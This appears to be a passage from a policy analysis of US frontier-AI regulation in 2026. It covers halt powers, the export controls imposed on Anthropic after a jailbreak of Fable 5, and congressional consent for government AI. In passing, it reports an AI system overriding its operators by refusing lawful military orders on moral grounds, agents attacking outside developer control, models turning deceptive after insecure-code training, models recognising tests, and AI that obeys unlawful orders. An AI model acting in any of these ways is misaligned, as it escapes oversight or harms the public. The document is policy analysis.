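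The FRONTIER Act would also bar every federal official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. Officials who wanted to repeat the export controls they imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 would then need a different reason, and a court might have to decide whether that reason was the real one.

### How officials would find out, and the November revision

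To keep officials informed, the July bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier has a reason to do so, because it can lose its licence if it misses a serious weakness in a model it assessed. But the Secretary has no duty to act on the referral. Smaller developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier, but they would have to report critical safety incidents, including losing control of a model.

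*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, wanted to go further after the attack on Hugging Face and pushed for new language on containing models. A containment rule would apply before anything went wrong, whereas a halt order responds to a risk officials have already found.

Trahan's revision of November 2026 would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of Politico's account. The disclosure and audit requirements matter more for a power to halt, because officials can learn about work inside a company only from the company and its auditors.

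The revision also changes which state laws the bill would override. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would have overridden closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's new version would override only weaker state laws. None of the reported changes concerns the halt order.

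The bill may lose its Republican author, Obernolte, over these changes. He had not agreed to them by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September he still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan published a summary of her revision on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that there was still no bill text.

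### Other versions of the power

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill with almost the same threshold for harm but a weaker government power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the details, which Politico first reported on 16 October. The government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on that scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act covers more risks, including chemical and nuclear weapons.

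The larger difference is that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one at all. In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

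Requiring a judge's order protects a company from an official with a political grudge, but it takes time and makes the judge choose between two sets of technical experts. The delay needn't be long, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval for anything longer, which would apply ratification to the government instead of the developer.

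The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to halt AI systems. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes the targets as systems that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm", which could be an easier test to meet than imminent risk. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, under rules due 90 days after enactment. This is a useful addition because a halt order achieves nothing if the developer can't carry it out. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is far too long for an attack that spreads by the hour. As Broadband Breakfast reports, defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, twice the civil penalty in the FRONTIER Act.

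The Kill Switch Act's weakness is still that it doesn't cover models a company keeps to itself. It could also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would cancel any other federal power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless the law granting that power expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that Homeland Security's shutdown orders were unenforceable.

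In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another version, according to a Reuters report relayed in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Unless the bill gives officials access to models before release, they will often have no basis for a decision until the model is out.

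The European Commission can already act on general-purpose models without having to show that a catastrophe is imminent. Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the top civil penalty for one continuing violation under the FRONTIER Act. But the recall power applies to the European market, so it would do little about a model that staff in California use internally.

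| Version | Who can order a halt | What must be true | What the order can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, internal use and release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Release or use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | The system is capable of catastrophic harm | Large commercial systems |
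| Senate draft | The federal government | The model is unsafe | Release |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | A halt is necessary and appropriate | Supply on the European market |

### What delay costs and what it prevents

Whether approval or a power to halt is cheaper depends mainly on how much harm a dangerous model does before officials stop it. The earlier formula for reviews needs two changes to show this. H now counts only the harm done before a halt takes effect, which the formula wrote as r × H, and the cost of delay, D, becomes d months at a cost to society of b a month. With p still the chance that a model is dangerous and q the chance that a review catches it, approval first is cheaper when

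p × q × H > d × b.

With the purely illustrative values p = 2%, q = 0.7, d = 1.5 months and b = $1 billion, the delay costs $1.5 billion per model, and the review prevents 0.02 × 0.7 = 1.4% of H on average. Approval is therefore the cheaper rule only if H exceeds about $107 billion.

If a dangerous model on an online service did $1 billion of damage a day, officials would have about 107 days to notice and stop it. That should be enough time for visible harms, such as fraud or a wave of computer break-ins, and for those a power to halt looks clearly better.

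The delay in the example is realistic for current proposals. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require a government review before release. The review would take 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy its model. This limits how long slow officials can hold up a release, but it also allows a model to be released before its review is finished.

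Other assumptions change the result a great deal.

| Assumption changed | H above which approval is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | $107 billion |
| Review takes one month | $71 billion |
| Review takes three months | $214 billion |
| One model in ten is dangerous | $21 billion |
| One model in 1,000 is dangerous | $2.1 trillion |
| A month's delay costs $100 million | $11 billion |

The last row may be closer to the truth for many releases. Customers can keep using the old model while they wait for a new one, so a delay deprives them only of the improvement. If the improvement is modest, approval becomes much easier to justify. The share of dangerous models is harder to estimate, and reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of a hundred, which is enough to change whether approval is justified.

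Open weights change H far more than any of these. The FRONTIER Act tries to deal with copies by applying an order to modified versions of a halted model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who has already downloaded the weights and runs them independently can keep doing so. The Secretary can't issue a separate order against that person either, unless they are also a frontier developer.

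For open weights, then, H is nearly all the harm the model will ever do. If that harm is $1 trillion, a review prevents $14 billion of it on average, more than nine times the cost of the delay. Officials might not have a chance to step in just before publication, because a developer would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks only by the time it released the weights, and could publish both on the same day.

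Some harms from online services are just as hard to undo, and for these it matters little that the developer can switch the service off. If a model gives somebody a workable design for a pathogen, halting the model the next day doesn't take the design away.

The formula leaves out the cost of mistaken halts. At $1 billion a month, halting a harmless model for the full 135 days would cost $4.5 billion. Delaying every model by a month and a half would cost $1.5 billion per model, so mistaken halts would cost as much on average only if officials made them with one model in three. Even fairly careless officials should do better than that, so mistaken halts are not a good reason to prefer licensing.

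### Whether "imminent" comes too late

The main objection to the FRONTIER Act is that officials would have to wait until a catastrophe was close. Some of the bill's supporters share this worry. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to let the government push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

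Under the bill, a verifier assesses whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. But the Secretary could not halt a model that failed this test while any catastrophe was still months away. By the time the Secretary could act, the model might have copied itself beyond the company's reach.

The attack on Hugging Face would have been a difficult case because the agents carried out a cyberattack outside their developer's control, but the damage was far below the bill's threshold. To halt the model, the Secretary would have had to show that further use could foreseeably lead to something much worse. Otherwise the developer would only have had to report the incident. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, treated disclosure as the main remedy. In a statement that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published with the bill, Houchin said that incidents like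 this shouldn't be kept secret.

Supporters can reply that the definition is broader than the word "imminent" suggests, because it requires only the risk to be present or impending, not the catastrophe. If anyone can use a model that would help a beginner make a weapon, there is a foreseeable risk today, even if nobody has tried. On this reading, which is plausible but not certain, the Secretary could act on test results alone. A court might ask why Congress added "imminent" if any foreseeable risk was enough, and a cautious Secretary might wait for stronger evidence to avoid losing in court.

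Congress could remove the doubt by lowering the threshold, for instance to allow a halt whenever a model's risks seem to outweigh its benefits. Officials could then act earlier, but they could also stop almost any model they disliked, because both sides of that comparison are partly guesswork. Developers would ask for informal clearance before every release, which would be licensing in practice, but with no deadline for the government to answer.

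It would be better to keep the high threshold for a halt and add smaller powers below it. Officials could order a company to fix a named weakness within 30 days, and containment rules like those Subramanyam wanted could apply from the start of testing. Developers could also be required to give two weeks' notice before publishing weights, which would give officials time to issue a halt order while it could still work. On the illustrative figures, that notice would cost about $0.5 billion for each open model and nothing for the others.

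## The case against government approval, and the United States in 2026

Prior approval and a power to halt both depend on officials acting fairly, and opponents of government approval doubt that they will. An official who dislikes an applicant can ask for one more test to delay approval. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) predicts that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would bring political favouritism, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. He thinks retaliation is especially likely with AI because people use it to express themselves. A chatbot's answers about the president, for example, may annoy him.

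Opponents of government approval can point to a legal fight described in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. The fight began in February 2026, when the Defense Department set out to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the label followed Anthropic's objections to the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Center fears that an administration that acts this way could secretly demand changes to what a model says before allowing its release. A company waiting for permission would have little reason to complain in public, so outsiders might never find out.

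Approval also favours companies that are already large, even if every official is honest. If an application costs $20 million in testing and legal work, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. The large developer can also keep staff in Washington who know the examiners and help write the tests. Supporters answer that a compute threshold spares most small companies, because few can afford a training run large enough to cross it. That is a good answer on cost, but the threshold doesn't help a newcomer trying to reach the frontier.

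Delay hurts users, and it may hurt network defenders most. A flaw that a new model could find in a day stays open throughout a 60-day review. The review slows only the defenders if attackers already have a comparable model from abroad. Otherwise it slows both sides, and the result depends on which side would have made better use of the model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that the kind of process the government used for that model keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including defenders.

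### Whether a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are most hostile to prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. Opponents argue that a licence to publish a model is much like a licence to publish a book. That argument can succeed only if a court accepts that some part of a model, or what people do with it, counts as speech.

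The most useful precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein could not publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, without an arms-export licence. He argued that this stopped him from teaching his work or presenting it at conferences, and a federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. An appeals court then distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The case never reached the Supreme Court, which has still not decided whether software is speech.

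Mark and Scher apply that distinction to AI. The First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with each other. Weights are closer to object code, because nobody can read trillions of numbers as an argument or debate them one at a time. On this view, the government could restrict the release of a model's weights more easily than it could restrict a paper explaining how to train the model.

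Opponents have a better argument when they focus on what models produce. A person who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the result. American law also protects the right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda. If officials keep a model off the market, they take away a tool for speaking and a source of reading material, whether or not the weights themselves count as speech.

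Supporters of prior approval reply that training and release are conduct, which the government may regulate even when doing so affects speech. A city can enforce its fire code at a printing plant, even if the inspection delays the next edition, because the inspection doesn't depend on what the edition says. The same reasoning covers rules for securing computing clusters or isolating agents during tests. It works less well for a test of whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, because the examiner has to judge what the model writes.

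That difference affects how strictly a court would examine a rule. If a rule ignores content, the government must show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. Courts have allowed several restrictions on software on similar grounds, including limits on files that help people make untraceable guns. If a rule depends on content, the government must meet a much harder test and show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. It can still succeed. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes, without requiring proof that the groups in the case planned an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think a rule against help with biological weapons fits that precedent well, while some judges may find the loss of control over an AI system too abstract.

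A licensing system can survive even if the court treats it as a restraint on speech. It then needs four safeguards:

- clear standards for approval and refusal
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A flat ban on publication faces a tougher legal test. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Under the test Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A judge did stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject. Supporters of a ban on publishing AI research would struggle to produce evidence of harm as strong as that for nuclear weapons.

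Critics of mandatory safety tests add that training a model to pass them may change what it says about other things. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code. Safety training might have unwanted effects on political answers too. Mark and Scher acknowledge the problem and hope that a better understanding of models will reduce it.

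The First Amendment therefore seems more likely to shape a licensing law than to prevent one. It is a serious obstacle to a system that lets officials refuse a model for any reason, but a smaller one to a system with published tests and deadlines. Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would have to create the system, because American courts expect an agency to have clear authority from Congress before it decides something so important. In 2026 the executive branch acted without such a statute.

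### The order of 2 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House prepared an executive order in response and invited leading AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about how restrictive the testing should be and whether to make it mandatory. Under an earlier draft, the government would have requested 90 days of access before publication. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the signed version reduced this to about a month.

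President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well models carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before the first outside partners received it, and help officials choose those partners.

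The order cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and the laws, but no particular statute. It places no duty on developers. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause covers only section 3, on testing, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Officials could therefore demand a licence under a different statute without breaking the clause, and they did so within ten days. Many people still cited it later as a broken promise.

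Reddy argues that the framework would have become close to compulsory anyway. The test is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials also help to choose who gets early access, and no developer wants its rivals' customers to get it when its own don't. Reddy also considers whether a developer might instead ignore the framework and bet that the government would do nothing, but that looked like a bad bet after 12 June.

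### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told the company this release would be the first test of the new order.

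Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government export directive barring every foreign national from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone worldwide, including American users.

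The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which requires a company to get an export licence for something it could previously do without one. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Just Security, another legal website, says the department usually sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. The department based its letter to Anthropic on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

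The government's legal theory probably depends on the deemed export rule. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, the law treats that as an export to France. Officials in effect applied this rule to people using a model over the internet. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether the rule reaches that far, because someone who asks a model a question never receives the model. They do receive an answer, which might contain controlled information, but the letter restricted the models and did not identify any particular answers.

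Loveless sets out the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export rules have long covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and an advanced model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about technical details later. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that export controls work only where there are physical goods to track.

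The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had caused the controls, and another source said the company had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

The technical dispute matters more because it bears on whether there was an emergency. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable users access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by contrast, reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws in the company's tests. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated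 in the Amazon report. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the results are Anthropic's own, and the government has not published the evidence needed to check them.

Anthropic also objected to the standard itself. It believes no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would stop almost every new release.

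### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of approved cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department's letter left the restrictions on Fable in place (Fortune, 2026). By then, some defenders had gone two weeks without a tool that Anthropic had released specifically for them. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after 19 days offline.

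Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government's response to one jailbreak thus gave it a say over future models as well. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

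The review did lead Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. Anthropic found that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were a weak reason for a worldwide shutdown.

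Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision to impose the controls and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Because Anthropic negotiated its way out of the controls, the legal theory behind them remains unsettled, and Tech Policy Press describes the government's authority as still open to debate.

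### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

Before the controls on Anthropic had ended, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Its source said that officials made the request because the model had abilities like those of Mythos.

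Neither office claimed a legal power to stop the release. OpenAI agreed anyway and on 26 June began a limited preview, sharing the names of its partners with the government. It said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that it was cooperating because it saw this as the best route to a wider release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

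The wait of about 12 days for GPT-5.6 was short compared with the 30, 60 or 90 days that the bills in Congress would allow officials for a review. That should be fairly reassuring to anyone who opposes approval because of delay. But without published standards, nobody outside the negotiations can say what OpenAI had to show or whether officials would have accepted the same evidence from another company.

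### From the August framework to the auditors' deadline

The June order gave agencies until about 1 August to design the voluntary framework. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a few days before the deadline, important questions remained open, including how reviews would work and whether the process was really voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but chose not to publish it, and several senators wrote to ask what was in it.

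Classifying the cyber test makes some sense, because a developer who had seen the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn from them. Those reasons don't justify hiding the deadlines, the grounds for refusing a request, or how officials choose early partners. The Center for American Progress warns that if a party's national committee can be a trusted partner, the administration could give the Republicans a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, without telling anyone.

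In September, the Associated Press reported, Trump and six leading technology companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to adopt internal controls and use an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. The Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body whose head Trump named in October, has set a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors. A company that missed the deadline would not break any law, but after what happened in June it might reasonably worry about what else the government could do.

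| 2026 | What the government did | Legal authority claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Ordered agencies to design voluntary testing | The president's general authority |
| 12 June | Required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Late June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | None |
| Early August | Finished the testing framework without publishing it | The order of 2 June |
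| September | Agreed an accord on internal controls and auditors | None |

The government could enforce only the export controls against a company. The other steps relied on cooperation, but after 12 June developers had good reason to cooperate. The Center for American Progress therefore calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice, although no single step created one.

### Abuse of power, or the lack of a law

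Opponents have strong evidence that the government used its power badly. It imposed a worldwide shutdown without explaining the danger in writing, and Anthropic received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The public learned about the main technical claim from journalists. Londoño argues that even an FDA for AI, which he opposes, would have been better, because an established agency must give technical reasons for its decisions and allow appeals.

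The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is weaker. The quarrel over military use makes that motive plausible, but officials also held back OpenAI, which had cooperated for weeks and had signed its own contract with the Defense Department. That suggests they were worried about what the new models could do. They treated OpenAI more gently, but they approached it before release, when a request was enough. Without published reasons, outsiders can't rule out either explanation, which is a good argument against giving officials such wide discretion.

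The shutdown is also a poor example to use against prior approval, because Fable was already on the market. Officials stopped a model that Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to, as they would under a power to halt. A review before release might have settled the argument about jailbreaks before customers depended on the model. Anthropic had worked with the government to test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the result bound neither side. With formal approval, Anthropic would at least have known that the government permitted the release.

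The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override it. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Londoño is much more suspicious of regulators, but he also asks Congress for a system with clear limits that applies only to significant risks. Critics with very different politics have therefore drawn a similar lesson from the summer, which counts against unlimited discretion more than against approval itself.

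Opponents can reply that a new statute might give the same officials another way to restrict models. If Congress created a licence and left export controls as they were, an official who lost a dispute under the new law could send another letter under the old one. The Center would address this by applying the same protections to any restriction on a model, whatever law the government uses. This is broader than the exclusivity clause in the FRONTIER Act, which applies only when the government acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk. It would be a sensible addition to any of the current bills.

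Even good procedures might not have brought Fable back sooner. If Anthropic's tests were right, Lutnick would have struggled to show the imminent catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act requires. But a provisional order under the Act can run for 45 days before a court reviews the evidence, so a 19-day shutdown could have ended without court review.

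## The case for legislative consent to the government's own AI

Licences and halt orders restrain developers but do little about the executive's own use of AI. On 13 April 2026 the federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Some uses are far from routine. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was used in the American raid to seize Venezuela's president and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran.

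Cullen O'Keefe (2026), research director of the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive should need Congress's approval before it uses AI in the functions most open to abuse. He published the article in May, after a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Much of the debate over that case concerned which uses of AI the law should allow. O'Keefe focuses more on who should approve a particular system, because he doubts Congress can settle every use in advance.

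### Officials who can refuse

A president needs other people to carry out an order, and they can refuse. Soldiers and civil servants have a duty to obey the law, and they lack many of the legal protections a president has. Lawfare discusses a hypothetical from a Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy commando unit to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse. In a less extreme case, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and Forethought thinks they probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

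Unless the law requires otherwise, a government could build AI systems that obey every order. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call these "AI henchmen". Such systems would not fear prison or have a conscience, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

An unlawful order is less likely to meet resistance when fewer people are needed to carry it out. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein says that 20 people using Project Maven, the Defense Department's video-analysis system, now do work that once took 2,000. Suppose an unlawful order needs everyone's cooperation, and each person has an independent 1% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that nobody resists is about two in a billion with 2,000 people (0.99^2000) and about 82% with 20 (0.99^20). The real difference would be smaller,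 because colleagues influence each other and many of the 2,000 would never learn what the order was for. But a leader who could choose the remaining 20 for their loyalty would face even less resistance.

The public would also hear less about government abuses, which employees have sometimes exposed, as they did with the My Lai massacre in Vietnam and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect the government to design its AI to keep secrets, which would give officials a reason to use it for their most controversial work. Such systems could also finish a job before a court had time to stop it.

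Jack Goldsmith, a legal scholar, challenges this argument in a conversation with Rozenshtein, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy, so reluctant officials can also frustrate a lawful policy that people voted for. Goldsmith doesn't see why closer presidential control of the government amounts to dictatorship if the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein replies that nobody is sure how to build an AI system that reliably follows the law. He also asks people to imagine the same power in the hands of the party they oppose.

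Goldsmith doubts that the government is competent enough to automate itself within three to five years. That may be right for the whole executive branch, but Rozenshtein points out that automating a single task would be much easier. For example, officials could put every asylum application through a scoring model, and a president could have it set to reject or accept almost everyone.

Some members of Congress fear the opposite. At a roundtable in April, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026). Someone therefore has to decide which orders a military system should refuse, and O'Keefe doesn't want the executive to make that decision alone.

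### Why rules written in advance leave gaps

O'Keefe earlier proposed requiring government AI to follow the law. He still supports that but no longer thinks it is enough, because every law has gaps, a capable system will be good at finding them, and using a loophole is legal by definition.

His main example is a system that combines information the government already holds or can lawfully buy, including security camera footage and mortgage applications. The system looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and recommends whom to prosecute. It might catch thousands of criminals. But a malicious government could also use it against its opponents while sparing its allies, and defendants would struggle to prove that prosecutors had singled them out.

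Congress could ban that abuse, but it can't foresee every choice engineers will make about a system's training, tests and safeguards. AI companies have the same difficulty, so their written instructions for models rely on a general description of good character as well as some firm rules. O'Keefe thinks Congress would struggle to define good character in a statute but could judge whether a particular system has it, much as senators judge a nominee from past conduct.

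The comparison with a nominee is useful, but it somewhat overstates how much is known about a model. A nominee has usually spent decades in public or professional life, whereas a new model may have only a few months of test results. Those results may also be a poor guide to how the model will behave in government use if it can recognise when it is being tested.

### How Congress would approve a deployment

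Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas in which the executive could not use AI without explicit statutory permission. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, domestic intelligence, domestic military deployments and prosecutions. Many agencies could be wholly exempt. This keeps the number of approvals down but leaves out some disputed uses. For example, Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, criticises agencies for using language models to undo regulations with barely any human oversight, a use that O'Keefe's list would not cover.

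The same statute would give advance approval to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and to AI testing and development. O'Keefe thinks narrow systems are unlikely to replace enough officials to be destabilising, though he accepts that they carry serious risks of their own. Without testing and development, an agency would have nothing specific to show Congress. But Congress would have to define testing carefully, or an agency could run a "trial" on real suspects for years.

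For anything else, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the model, its safeguards and test results, and who could use the system and for what. After negotiating changes, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill that permitted this deployment and left the ban in place for every other system. The bill could limit the size of the deployment at first, or cancel the approval if officials broke a condition. It could also let the agency fix security flaws without returning to Congress, but forbid it to adapt the system for riskier work.

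Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. The threat to vendors could matter a good deal, because draft White House policies described in The Business of Government's *Weekly Roundup* (2026) would stop vendors from restricting by contract how agencies use their AI. A criminal statute would give vendors a reason to refuse to help that the government couldn't negotiate away. However, Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the company to retain any data, so a vendor may not know what its model is doing.

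O'Keefe compares parts of this scheme with three existing checks.

| Existing check | What it requires | What O'Keefe borrows | How his version differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | The Senate must consent to the most senior officials | A judgement on each candidate, with hearings and negotiation | Both chambers must pass a law |
| Posse Comitatus Act | The regular military can't enforce domestic law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly authorises it | A ban that stands until Congress makes an exception | Only a statute can authorise an exception |
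| Antideficiency Act | Federal employees can't spend more than Congress has appropriated | Penalties for employees who act without permission | Vendors face penalties too |

The comparison with confirmation explains why he wants Congress to look at individual systems. Senators examine only the top officials because they don't have time to interview every employee. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who ran the department.

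### An attack before Congress has voted

O'Keefe's article contains no emergency exception. Suppose intruders are spreading through the control systems of American power companies, and the Department of Homeland Security has a general-purpose AI agent that could trace them by searching private network traffic across the country. The agent has passed its tests, but Congress hasn't voted on it.

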